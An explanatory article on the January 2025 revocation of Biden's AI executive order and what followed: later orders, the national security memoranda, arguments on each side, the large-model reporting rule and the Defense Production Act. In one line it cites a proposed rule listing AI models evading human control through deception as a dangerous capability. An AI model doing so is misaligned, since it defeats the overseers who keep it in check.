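# Executive Order 14148 and the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI

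## What the order revoked and what it left in place

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, revoking 78 orders and memoranda of his predecessor, Joe Biden. One line revoked Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence. Biden's order, issued on 30 October 2023, had been the main federal instrument on AI safety. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies, and a later President can revoke it by signing a new one.

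By the time the Biden AI order was revoked, agencies had spent almost fifteen months carrying it out. They had published guidance, reports and proposed regulations, and Biden had followed the order with a memorandum on AI in national security. Revoking the order did not itself revoke these documents. Some outlasted it by weeks and one by more than sixteen months, so Biden's AI policy only partly ended on 20 January 2025.

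### The text of the rescission order

Trump states his reasons in two short paragraphs in section 1 (Federal Register, 2025). They concern diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in government, border policy, and the cost of climate regulation, but not AI. The phrase "artificial intelligence" occurs only once in the document, in the title of the order that Trump was revoking.

Section 2 lists the 78 revoked actions in date order, lettered (a) to (zzz). The Biden AI order is item (ggg), the 59th, between an order on moving beyond Covid-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and an order on sanctions in the West Bank. Each entry gives only a date and a title, without a reason for the revocation. Some entries are very minor, such as the one on the order of succession within the Department of Agriculture.

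Section 3 deals with what the revoked actions had left behind. It required agency heads to take immediate steps to end DEI practices. Under section 3(b), the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House coordinating bodies, had to review everything the government had done under the 78 actions and rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". They also had 45 days to propose more Biden actions for cancellation. Section 3(c) required the National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, which are presidential directives to the defense, intelligence and diplomatic agencies, and to recommend rescissions within 45 days, by 6 March 2025.

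### The Biden AI order in outline

The Biden AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The actions fell into eight areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, had to draft guidelines for safe AI development. Commerce also had to propose rules for cloud providers with foreign customers and require companies to report on their largest models. The State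 Department and the Department of Homeland Security had to streamline visas for AI specialists. Other agencies had to produce studies, for example on AI's potential to help or hinder the making of biological weapons. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to tell agencies how to govern their own AI, which it does through binding memoranda. The order encouraged independent regulators to act but set them no deadlines.

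Many of these tasks were one-off jobs due in 2024. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), the Biden administration reported at the end of that year that agencies had met their goals apart from a few 2025 deadlines. The revocation could not cancel studies that were already finished, but it could still end recurring work, work that was not yet due, and duties on companies.

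Equity is the only subject on which Trump's reasons in section 1 plausibly apply to Biden's AI order. One of that order's principles was that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights, and there it cited Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity, which Trump also revoked. Trump also revoked the order that established the Gender Policy Council, whose director sat on the White House council that coordinated AI policy. This link is an inference from the two texts, and it would explain an objection to only one of the AI order's eight areas.

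### What revocation does in law

An executive order has legal force if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. According to *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress (Richards 2021), an order stays in effect after its author leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone modifies or revokes it. A sitting President can normally revoke an order immediately, for any reason, without consulting the other branches. The exception is an order whose terms Congress has written into statute, which Congress had not done for Biden's AI order. Presidents routinely revoke earlier orders. In one example from Richards, George H. W. Bush issued an order in 1992 on notices about union membership in federal contracts, Bill Clinton revoked it, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009.

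What happens to the policies beneath an executive order depends on the form each one took. The Congressional Research Service made this point when Trump succeeded Obama, in analyses quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*. A new President can cancel orders immediately but cannot repeal a statute alone, and agency policy statements and rules each have their own procedure for revocation.

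Duties that rested on the order alone lapse without further action by an agency. For example, Biden had told agencies to run security reviews of federal data that could help someone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or offensive cyber tools. Those reviews were due on 22 January 2025, according to Harris and Jaikaran's calendar. Trump signed the rescission order two days earlier, so agencies that had not finished the reviews no longer had to.

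Documents that agencies have already issued stay in effect until the agency withdraws them. OMB had issued two memoranda because of the Biden AI order, M-24-10 on how agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it. Two days after the revocation, Wiley Rein's lawyers still treated the status of both as an open question and advised clients to watch for announcements. Both memoranda probably survived that week. M-24-10 also implemented two statutes, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, so it never depended on Biden's order alone. And on 23 January Trump told OMB to revise both memoranda, which would have been pointless if they were no longer in effect. This reading also fits what Obama did in 2009, when he revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking and separately told agencies to rescind the rules and policies that implemented them.

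Final regulations are harder to remove than guidance. Crowell & Moring's lawyers for government contractors discussed this in *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* (2025) because several of the other 77 actions had produced contract rules. To change one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, publish a final rule and then wait 30 days, a process that has sometimes taken years.

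Under the same procedure, a proposed rule binds nobody until it is final. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that ran the reporting scheme for large models, proposed a standing reporting rule in September 2024 but had not made it final when Trump revoked the order. Companies therefore had no obligations under that rule for him to lift.

The revocation did not change any statute. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require the reports on large models, and although that use ended, the Act remains in force, so any later President could try the same thing. The legal definition of AI also carried over. Biden's order took it from the US Code, and Trump's own AI order, issued three days after the revocation, cited the same provision.

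### The follow-up order

The follow-up order, Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, gives reasons that concern AI, which Executive Order 14148 did not. In its text, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and describes existing federal policies as barriers to innovation. Section 2 sets a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's global dominance in AI for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House released in July 2025.

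Section 5 required three officials (the President's science and technology adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the National Security Advisor) to immediately begin reviewing every policy, directive, regulation or other action taken under the Biden AI order. They then had to identify any that were inconsistent with the new policy or might obstruct it. Agency heads had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, agencies had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. OMB had 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise its two memoranda "as necessary", and it replaced both that April.

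This test was loose, because whether an action passed depended on how three advisers read a single sentence about dominance. The section set no deadline for the review and did not require the results to be published, so outsiders have to trace its effects agency by agency. The text required officials to terminate, suspend or revise only the actions that failed the test, but accounts often overstate this. According to a photo caption in Klare (2026), *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Trump ordered officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models.

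Trump's own documents have also caused some confusion about which order revoked Executive Order 14110. Section 1 of the follow-up order says, "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later section revokes anything, and section 5 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". In the preamble to Executive Order 14365, his December 2025 order on state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025), Trump credited the follow-up order with revoking what he called his predecessor's attempt to paralyze the industry. The notes to the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, attribute the revocation to section 2(ggg) of the rescission order, and the texts of the orders support this. The two orders were only three days apart, but which one revoked Executive Order 14110 determines when duties lapsed. It also separates the revocation, which was immediate and complete,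 from the review, which was gradual and selective.

### Orders that were not on the list

In his last week in office, Biden signed two more orders that dealt with AI, on 14 and 16 January 2025, and Trump left both off the list. The list includes two memoranda from 14 January and another order from 16 January, so the AI orders were not left off for lack of time.

Order 14141, of 14 January, dealt with infrastructure. Wiley Rein's summary describes a plan for the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centers, with provisions on private investment and on limiting environmental harm. Trump revoked the order six months later, on 23 July 2025, in section 4 of Order 14318, on permits for data centers, but kept the central idea of using federal land. Under the new order, the Interior and Energy departments offer sites on federal land to developers, and the Defense Department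 may lease land on military bases. The new order also loosens environmental review by telling agencies to find and create exclusions for qualifying projects, which include data centers needing more than 100 megawatts of new power and projects with at least $500 million in committed investment.

Order 14144, of 16 January, was a long order on cybersecurity with a section on AI. Trump amended it and did not revoke it. In the original, which OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, keeps on its website, the AI section had five tasks:

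- a pilot program on AI for the cyber defense of energy infrastructure
- a Defense Department program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense
- funding for new research datasets, and wider access to existing ones
- priority for research on topics such as the security of AI-written code and the design of secure AI systems
- the handling of flaws in AI software within agencies' normal systems for managing vulnerabilities

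Trump rewrote the section on 6 June 2025 through Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). He kept two tasks, opening existing datasets to academic researchers and handling flaws in AI software, and gave both a new deadline of 1 November 2025. He dropped the energy pilot, the Defense Department program, the funding for new datasets and the research priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the changes as line edits to a text that otherwise stayed in place, and adds that much of the work under Biden's original order either never started or was not taken up by the new administration. It summarizes the remaining AI work as improvements to the automation of cybersecurity, which is a little too narrow because the second remaining task concerns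 weaknesses in AI systems themselves.

Executive Order 14148 revoked a list of Biden's actions, so it left Trump's own first-term orders on AI in place. Order 13859 of February 2019 was about maintaining American leadership in AI, and Order 13960 of December 2020 was about trustworthy AI in the federal government. According to Wiley Rein, the two orders had NIST lead federal work on technical standards for AI and had OMB look for ways to lower barriers to its use. Agencies therefore still had presidential instructions on standards and trustworthy use after the Biden AI order was revoked.

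### The national security memorandum

The longest-lived of Biden's AI instruments came directly from the order that Trump revoked. Section 4.8 of that order called for a memorandum on AI in national security by July 2024, and Biden signed it on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites section 4.8 as its origin in its opening lines. In it, Biden set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build a stable international framework for governing AI. The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute at NIST the government's main point of contact for developers who volunteered their models for safety testing, before or after release.

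NSM-25 was a separate presidential directive, so revoking the Biden AI order did not revoke it. It did fall under the review in section 3(c) of the rescission order, with recommendations due by 6 March 2025. On 14 March, Trump signed *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked 18 more Biden actions, including two national security memoranda, NSM-3 on the foreign policy workforce and NSM-18 on arms transfers. NSM-25 was not on the list and remained formally in force for another fifteen months. That does not mean agencies acted on it, since the administration also left much of the cybersecurity order standing but did little with it.

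Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Because it also covers guidance, the memorandum is more thorough than the revocation of January 2025, when Trump cancelled the order but left the guidance under it to a review. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors, but gave no example of either.

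NSPM-11 is chiefly about adopting AI quickly and controlling suppliers. Agencies must bring in the most advanced models from several vendors and ensure that no company can disable or alter a system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also test systems, which have to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and use them in ways that respect the Constitution and privacy law. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports such protections in name only. Klare instead reads it, together with an executive order on AI security from the same week, as a turn toward caution after a period in which companies were fairly free to act as they chose.

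The timetable gives EPIC's worry some support. The old guidance ended the day Trump signed NSPM-11, but the new policy for governing AI in national security systems was due 90 days later, on 3 September 2026, and common testing methods were due on 3 October. Agencies' internal policies stayed in place over the summer, since Trump told agencies to update them once the new guidance was out. Two parts of NSM-25 have no counterpart in NSPM-11: the aim of an international framework for governing AI, and the testing role of the AI Safety Institute. NSPM-11 assigns testing methods to the defense and intelligence agencies, and it is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the institute.

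## The case for revocation, the case against it, and the view that little changed

Trump gave no AI-specific reason in the rescission order, but he and his allies had been arguing against Biden's AI order for more than a year. At a rally in late 2023, he promised to repeal it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, as Defense One (2024) reported. The Republican Party put the promise to repeal the order in its platform in the summer of 2024, calling the order dangerous and saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, the party offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." The pledge was already worrying some AI experts, according to TIME.

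### The case for revocation

Three days after the revocation, the White House gave its reasons in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). It said Biden's order had created "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI" that would stifle private innovation and threaten American leadership. It did not name any of these requirements.

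Supporters had described the burden more concretely at a House hearing in March 2024, summarized in the House Oversight Committee's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO* (2024). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had to report on models above a certain size. A company nearing that threshold would have to choose between growing past it and staying small to keep its sensitive data private. Chilson thought some companies would limit themselves artificially, which would hurt US leadership. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, doubted that the Commerce Department could protect such data from China, because hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before.

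Chilson's mechanism is plausible, but it was a prediction, and the committee cited no company that had held back. Mace also argued that reporting could scare away would-be innovators, but that seems less likely because the requirement covered only the most powerful models, which few newcomers could afford to build.

Mace's fuller argument, in the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), was about presidential power. She said that existing discrimination and consumer protection laws already applied to many uses of AI, and that Congress was deliberately moving slowly on the rest. Biden had nonetheless used the Defense Production Act's emergency powers in peacetime, she argued, and because AI is not a temporary emergency, those powers had "no logical sunset". A month before the hearing, attorneys general from twenty states had told the Commerce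 Secretary that the reporting scheme lacked legal authority.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden's unilateral order had also politicized the subject and derailed bipartisan momentum for legislation in Congress. After the revocation, he argued in another R Street piece, *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess*, that if lawmakers wanted an AI Safety Institute, they should authorize one and define its powers.

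This is probably the strongest part of the case because it does not depend on guesses about innovation. Someone could support everything Biden asked for and still think that Congress should have made those decisions. But the argument is stronger against duties on companies than against instructions to federal agencies, which Presidents routinely issue. Thierer extended it to the OMB memoranda on agencies' own use of AI, where it is weaker because the main memorandum also implemented two statutes. Mace herself welcomed the parts of the order that strengthened the government's AI workforce and its ability to contract with AI companies.

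The complaint about social aims is harder to assess. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025), Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation said Biden's approach gave agencies closed-door access to the most powerful systems, which let them press developers for "fixes" before release. He called this an attempt to "encode censorship into AI from the start". His example was Google's Gemini, which had produced historically false images, including Black Nazis. He blamed the images on companies' wish to appease the Biden administration.

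The Gemini images are evidence that a company overcorrected for bias, but not that officials asked it to. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* noted that Biden's order did not restrict free speech, though it directed agencies to guard against discrimination and other harms from AI. The public knew little about how the confidential exchanges between companies and the government worked, so outsiders could neither confirm nor rule out Cochrane's suspicion.

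Most of these arguments involved competition with China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump backer, had objected in 2024 to the idea that Americans would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. Senator Ted Budd later praised the repeal in similar terms in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Enables Americans to Make the Best and Most of Themselves*, favoring free markets over "needless overregulation". NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, celebrated the repeal because it thought Biden's order would have slowed innovation to the speed of the federal bureaucracy. The Washington Times (2025) reported a different argument from Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who wrote that AI had many problems but that solving most of them required faster innovation.

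### The case against revocation

Alondra Nelson, who had been Biden's acting head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, condemned the repeal the day it happened in the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. She asked whether it had been too much to expect developers to be open about their safety testing, or agencies to set standards to guard against cybersecurity and other risks. She called the revocation "politically-motivated", said it came with "no thoughtful replacement", and described it as payback to Silicon Valley billionaires.

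Nelson also responded to the argument about innovation, arguing that an unprotected public would be unable to take up the benefits of AI. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Americans already had some of the highest rates of mistrust of AI in the developed world, so addressing their concerns would help companies sell their products. If she is right, some precautions speed adoption even though they slow developers down. Neither side measured which effect is larger.

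The government's clearest immediate loss on 20 January was the power to require information from AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the repeal halted companies' reports on their most powerful models, including safety test results. The AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under its own existing powers, and MeriTalk noted that it had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The legal scholar Frazier therefore overstated the change in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025) by describing the repeal as reversing the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones.

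Critics also feared for people affected by the government's own AI. Biden's OMB had told agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or else stop using them. Known failures supported the concern, including medical chatbots that gave false information and face recognition that contributed to wrongful arrests of Black men. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Biden official, had warned about the OMB memorandum before the revocation: "If it is taken down, we will have no protections at all." Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) repeated the warning the day after Trump signed. Taken literally, the warning is too strong, because revoking the order did not itself rescind the memorandum and laws against discrimination still applied. But those laws mostly help people after they have been harmed, while the memorandum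 required agencies to check for harm beforehand.

Trump's first-term AI orders, which were still in force, were probably a poor substitute for Biden's. Route Fifty cited Stanford researchers who found that agencies had been spotty in implementing those earlier orders but had made progress on Biden's governance requirements.

The follow-up order did not satisfy Nelson either. She called it "backward looking" because agencies would have to review programs "with an implicit intent to unwind them", even though those programs were already helping people. In Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025), other critics said that dropping protections such as those against biased algorithms would let AI spread unchecked.

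### The view that little changed

Before Trump took office, Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) suggested that his repeal might be "more of a rebrand than a repeal". Agencies had already met more than 100 deadlines, and most of Biden's order did not try to regulate private companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed the tasks in Biden's order.

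"The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Agencies had written their reports, and companies and state governments could build on them. She added that much of the work followed priorities Trump had set in his first term. On this view, revocation did little to lift burdens or remove protections.

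Those who argue that little changed often find support in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), an Associated Press report that describes the agencies' work as "largely done". But the reporters also identified "one major piece that remained" until the revocation, the requirement that companies share details of their most powerful models. MacKenzie made the same exception in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The claim that little changed is therefore accurate about the number of tasks affected, but much weaker about their importance.

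Some of the finished tasks had also produced work that needed upkeep. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sorted the results of Biden's order into standalone projects, guidelines, programs and regulations, and expected only the standalone projects to survive easily. One vulnerable program was the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gave researchers computing power, data and models. ARI expected the pilot's existing projects to continue but thought it might stop accepting new ones. Axios listed tasks that weren't due until after the inauguration, including creating at least four new research institutes by April 2025 and issuing guidance on labeling the government's AI output by June.

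ARI still judged the immediate impact "limited", and that seems right for the first week, except for the reporting duty. But Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, said agencies froze work on Biden's AI policies after the repeal. He called the follow-up order "a placeholder until the administration has a chance to develop a full strategy". The Council on Foreign Relations expected the practical effect to depend on how OMB rewrote its memoranda. It thought Trump might keep much of Biden's work, start over, or repeal it without replacing it.

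### A mixed response from industry

The technology industry's record on Biden's attempts to control it is mixed, although the Washington Examiner said the industry had "always opposed" them. Before Biden signed his order, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public commitments welcoming third-party oversight. ARI and a technology trade association later led a coalition of more than 45 groups asking Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir were among the supporters.

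Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, was optimistic about the new administration and thought Biden's order was too long, but he declined to say what in it was harmful. "There's certainly some parts of it that we strongly agree with," he said. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, complained of vague and burdensome rules and thought it was too early to regulate AI as a category. Yet he considered "basic monitoring and oversight capacity for the top AI labs" essential for national security, which is close to what critics of revocation wanted to keep.

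### Who has changed position

The largest shift came from the administration. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned against "hand-wringing about safety", and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws, alarmed officials. By May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, was talking about releasing such models only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change "a 180" in Goldman's *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was milder than what Hassett had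 described, because it made review before release voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives at frontier AI companies told Politico in June 2026 that the administration's improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. By then, the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and pressed OpenAI to limit a release, PYMNTS reported. The executives' complaint is about unpredictability, so it does not show that they now want Biden's rules. It is also unclear how many of them had supported revocation.

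Other supporters of revocation have not changed their position. Andreessen was still attacking Biden's approach in 2026, according to Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026). Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against a testing order in May 2026. NetChoice still defends the repeal and worries that the new voluntary review will become mandatory. Thierer objected to the administration's "vibe shift" in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026).

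### The two questions that divide the camps

One disagreement is over whether the government should require private firms to share information and take precautions. Mace and Thierer objected to Biden doing so without clear authority from Congress, while Nelson considered openness about safety tests a modest request. The disagreement does not simply follow party lines, since Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, jointly called for mandatory safety audits of frontier models in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Trump's June order, by contrast, states that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) cites this provision in disputing that the order was a reversal.

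The other disagreement is factual. It is about whether public testing capacity and protections outlived the order, which depends on what each agency did after the revocation. Givens and the Council on Foreign Relations could call the revocation minor in January 2025 because the AI Safety Institute, the OMB memoranda and the agencies' published guidance were still in place. Nelson and Venkatasubramanian expected the administration to dismantle them.

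## Reporting on large models and screening of synthetic DNA

Two parts of Biden's AI order had large effects outside government, so they are a good test of whether Washington should make private firms share information and take precautions. Developers of very large AI models had to report to the Commerce Department until Trump revoked the order. Biden also used research grants to push sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA to screen their orders and customers. That policy survived the revocation, but Trump reopened it for revision with a separate order in May 2025.

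### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the Biden AI order covered companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models, and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. It defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. BIS repeated the definition in its proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

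Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they kept them secure. They also had to report the results of red-team testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model fail or do harm, and what they had done in response. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The section required only information, and companies did not need government approval to train or release a model.

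Biden's order set its reporting thresholds in computing power because nobody can measure a model's dangers before training it. The requirements covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

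A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. With two trillion parameters and the same data, it would need 1.8 × 10^26, and the developer would have to report.

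In September 2024, BIS thought that few if any models then in use had been trained with enough compute to pass the threshold. xAI's Grok 3, released a month after the revocation, was probably among the first public models to pass it. So Trump ended the reporting duty at about the time it would have started to matter for released models.

### The survey and the proposed rule

BIS first collected this information through a mandatory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The rule it proposed that September would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the six months after the notice was due. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer, with shorter deadlines for corrections and follow-up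 questions. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

BIS also proposed counting only clusters with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in Biden's order, and leaving biological models to a separate survey.

BIS expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. With only five, each would need half of one employee's time. The agency's estimates could be too low, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the paperwork to seriously burden firms that can afford such training runs. The White House's complaint about "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" is therefore weak if it refers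 to the hours involved.

The risk to confidentiality is a better objection. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing what companies submit unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. But the law does not stop hackers, whom Mace worried about at the 2024 hearing. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

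It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposed rule, but this matters little in practice because the rule was never final. BIS had cited both the Act and Biden's order as its authority, and the instruction to collect these reports ended when the order was revoked.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers used their computers to train large models that could help with malicious hacking. The proposal relied on the President's emergency economic powers. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction behind the training reports. The identity checks came from an order Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, and the revocation did not affect that order. Commerce had finalized neither requirement by January 2025.

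### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Most of the Defense Production Act of 1950 concerns supply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the President make companies put government contracts first, and Title III lets him pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Section 705 contains the power to demand information, which covers whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act and expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

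BIS based its argument on that provision. Makers of military vehicles, satellites and security software already used AI, and BIS expected dual-use foundation models to make these products much better. It argued that the government therefore had to know which companies were building such models and whether defense suppliers would be able to get them. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, BIS argued that the government had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models, which was why BIS asked about tests on biological weapons and self-replication.

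Critics objected that an Act for securing industrial supply does not authorize the oversight of a new technology. This objection has some force, but it is stronger against some of the questions than others. Who is building large models and where the computing clusters are located are ordinary questions about industrial capacity. Test results on reliability also matter to a buyer of military equipment. Testing whether a model could influence real or virtual events, one of the subjects BIS listed, is much less closely related to industrial supply. If the Act covered such a test because an enemy might use the model, it would also cover almost any dangerous product.

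The proposed rule was also unusual in form. BIS describes its normal surveys as covering matters such as employment, supply chains and production. For example, a survey announced in November 2026 and listed by Newsroom America will ask roughly 500 manufacturing entities what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. A permanent duty to report every quarter, including on safety tests, looks more like regulation than a study of an industry. BIS anticipated this objection, saying that AI was changing quickly enough to need an "ongoing assessment". No court ruled on the objection before Trump revoked the order.

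Other administrations have also stretched the Act, for purposes other than AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for defining national defense ever more broadly and using the Act to subsidize favored industries. Trump's second administration has invoked it for minerals and energy. This history makes the Act's use for AI less unusual, but it doesn't settle whether Congress meant to allow that use.

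As of early December 2026, a President could still try the same thing, but the Defense Production Act's information power will lapse on 11 December without another extension. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the sections exempt from expiry, and the information power is not among them. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The President signed that law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

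A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The House bill would limit when a President can put government contracts first and widen the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events. The wider definition would, if anything, strengthen a future argument for asking about biological risks.

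While the Act is in force, the Commerce Department could probably send AI companies a new survey without a new executive order on AI. BIS relied on a general 2012 delegation of the President's powers, which the Congressional Research Service still treated as current in August 2026. A quarterly reporting requirement like the one proposed in 2024 would need a new rule.

### The voluntary review and the companies' accord

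Trump's administration took a different approach in Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order provides for voluntary government access to covered frontier models, meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the government. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, draws attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

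Developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end with that limited release, and the public release could come considerably later. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in industry had pushed for 14.

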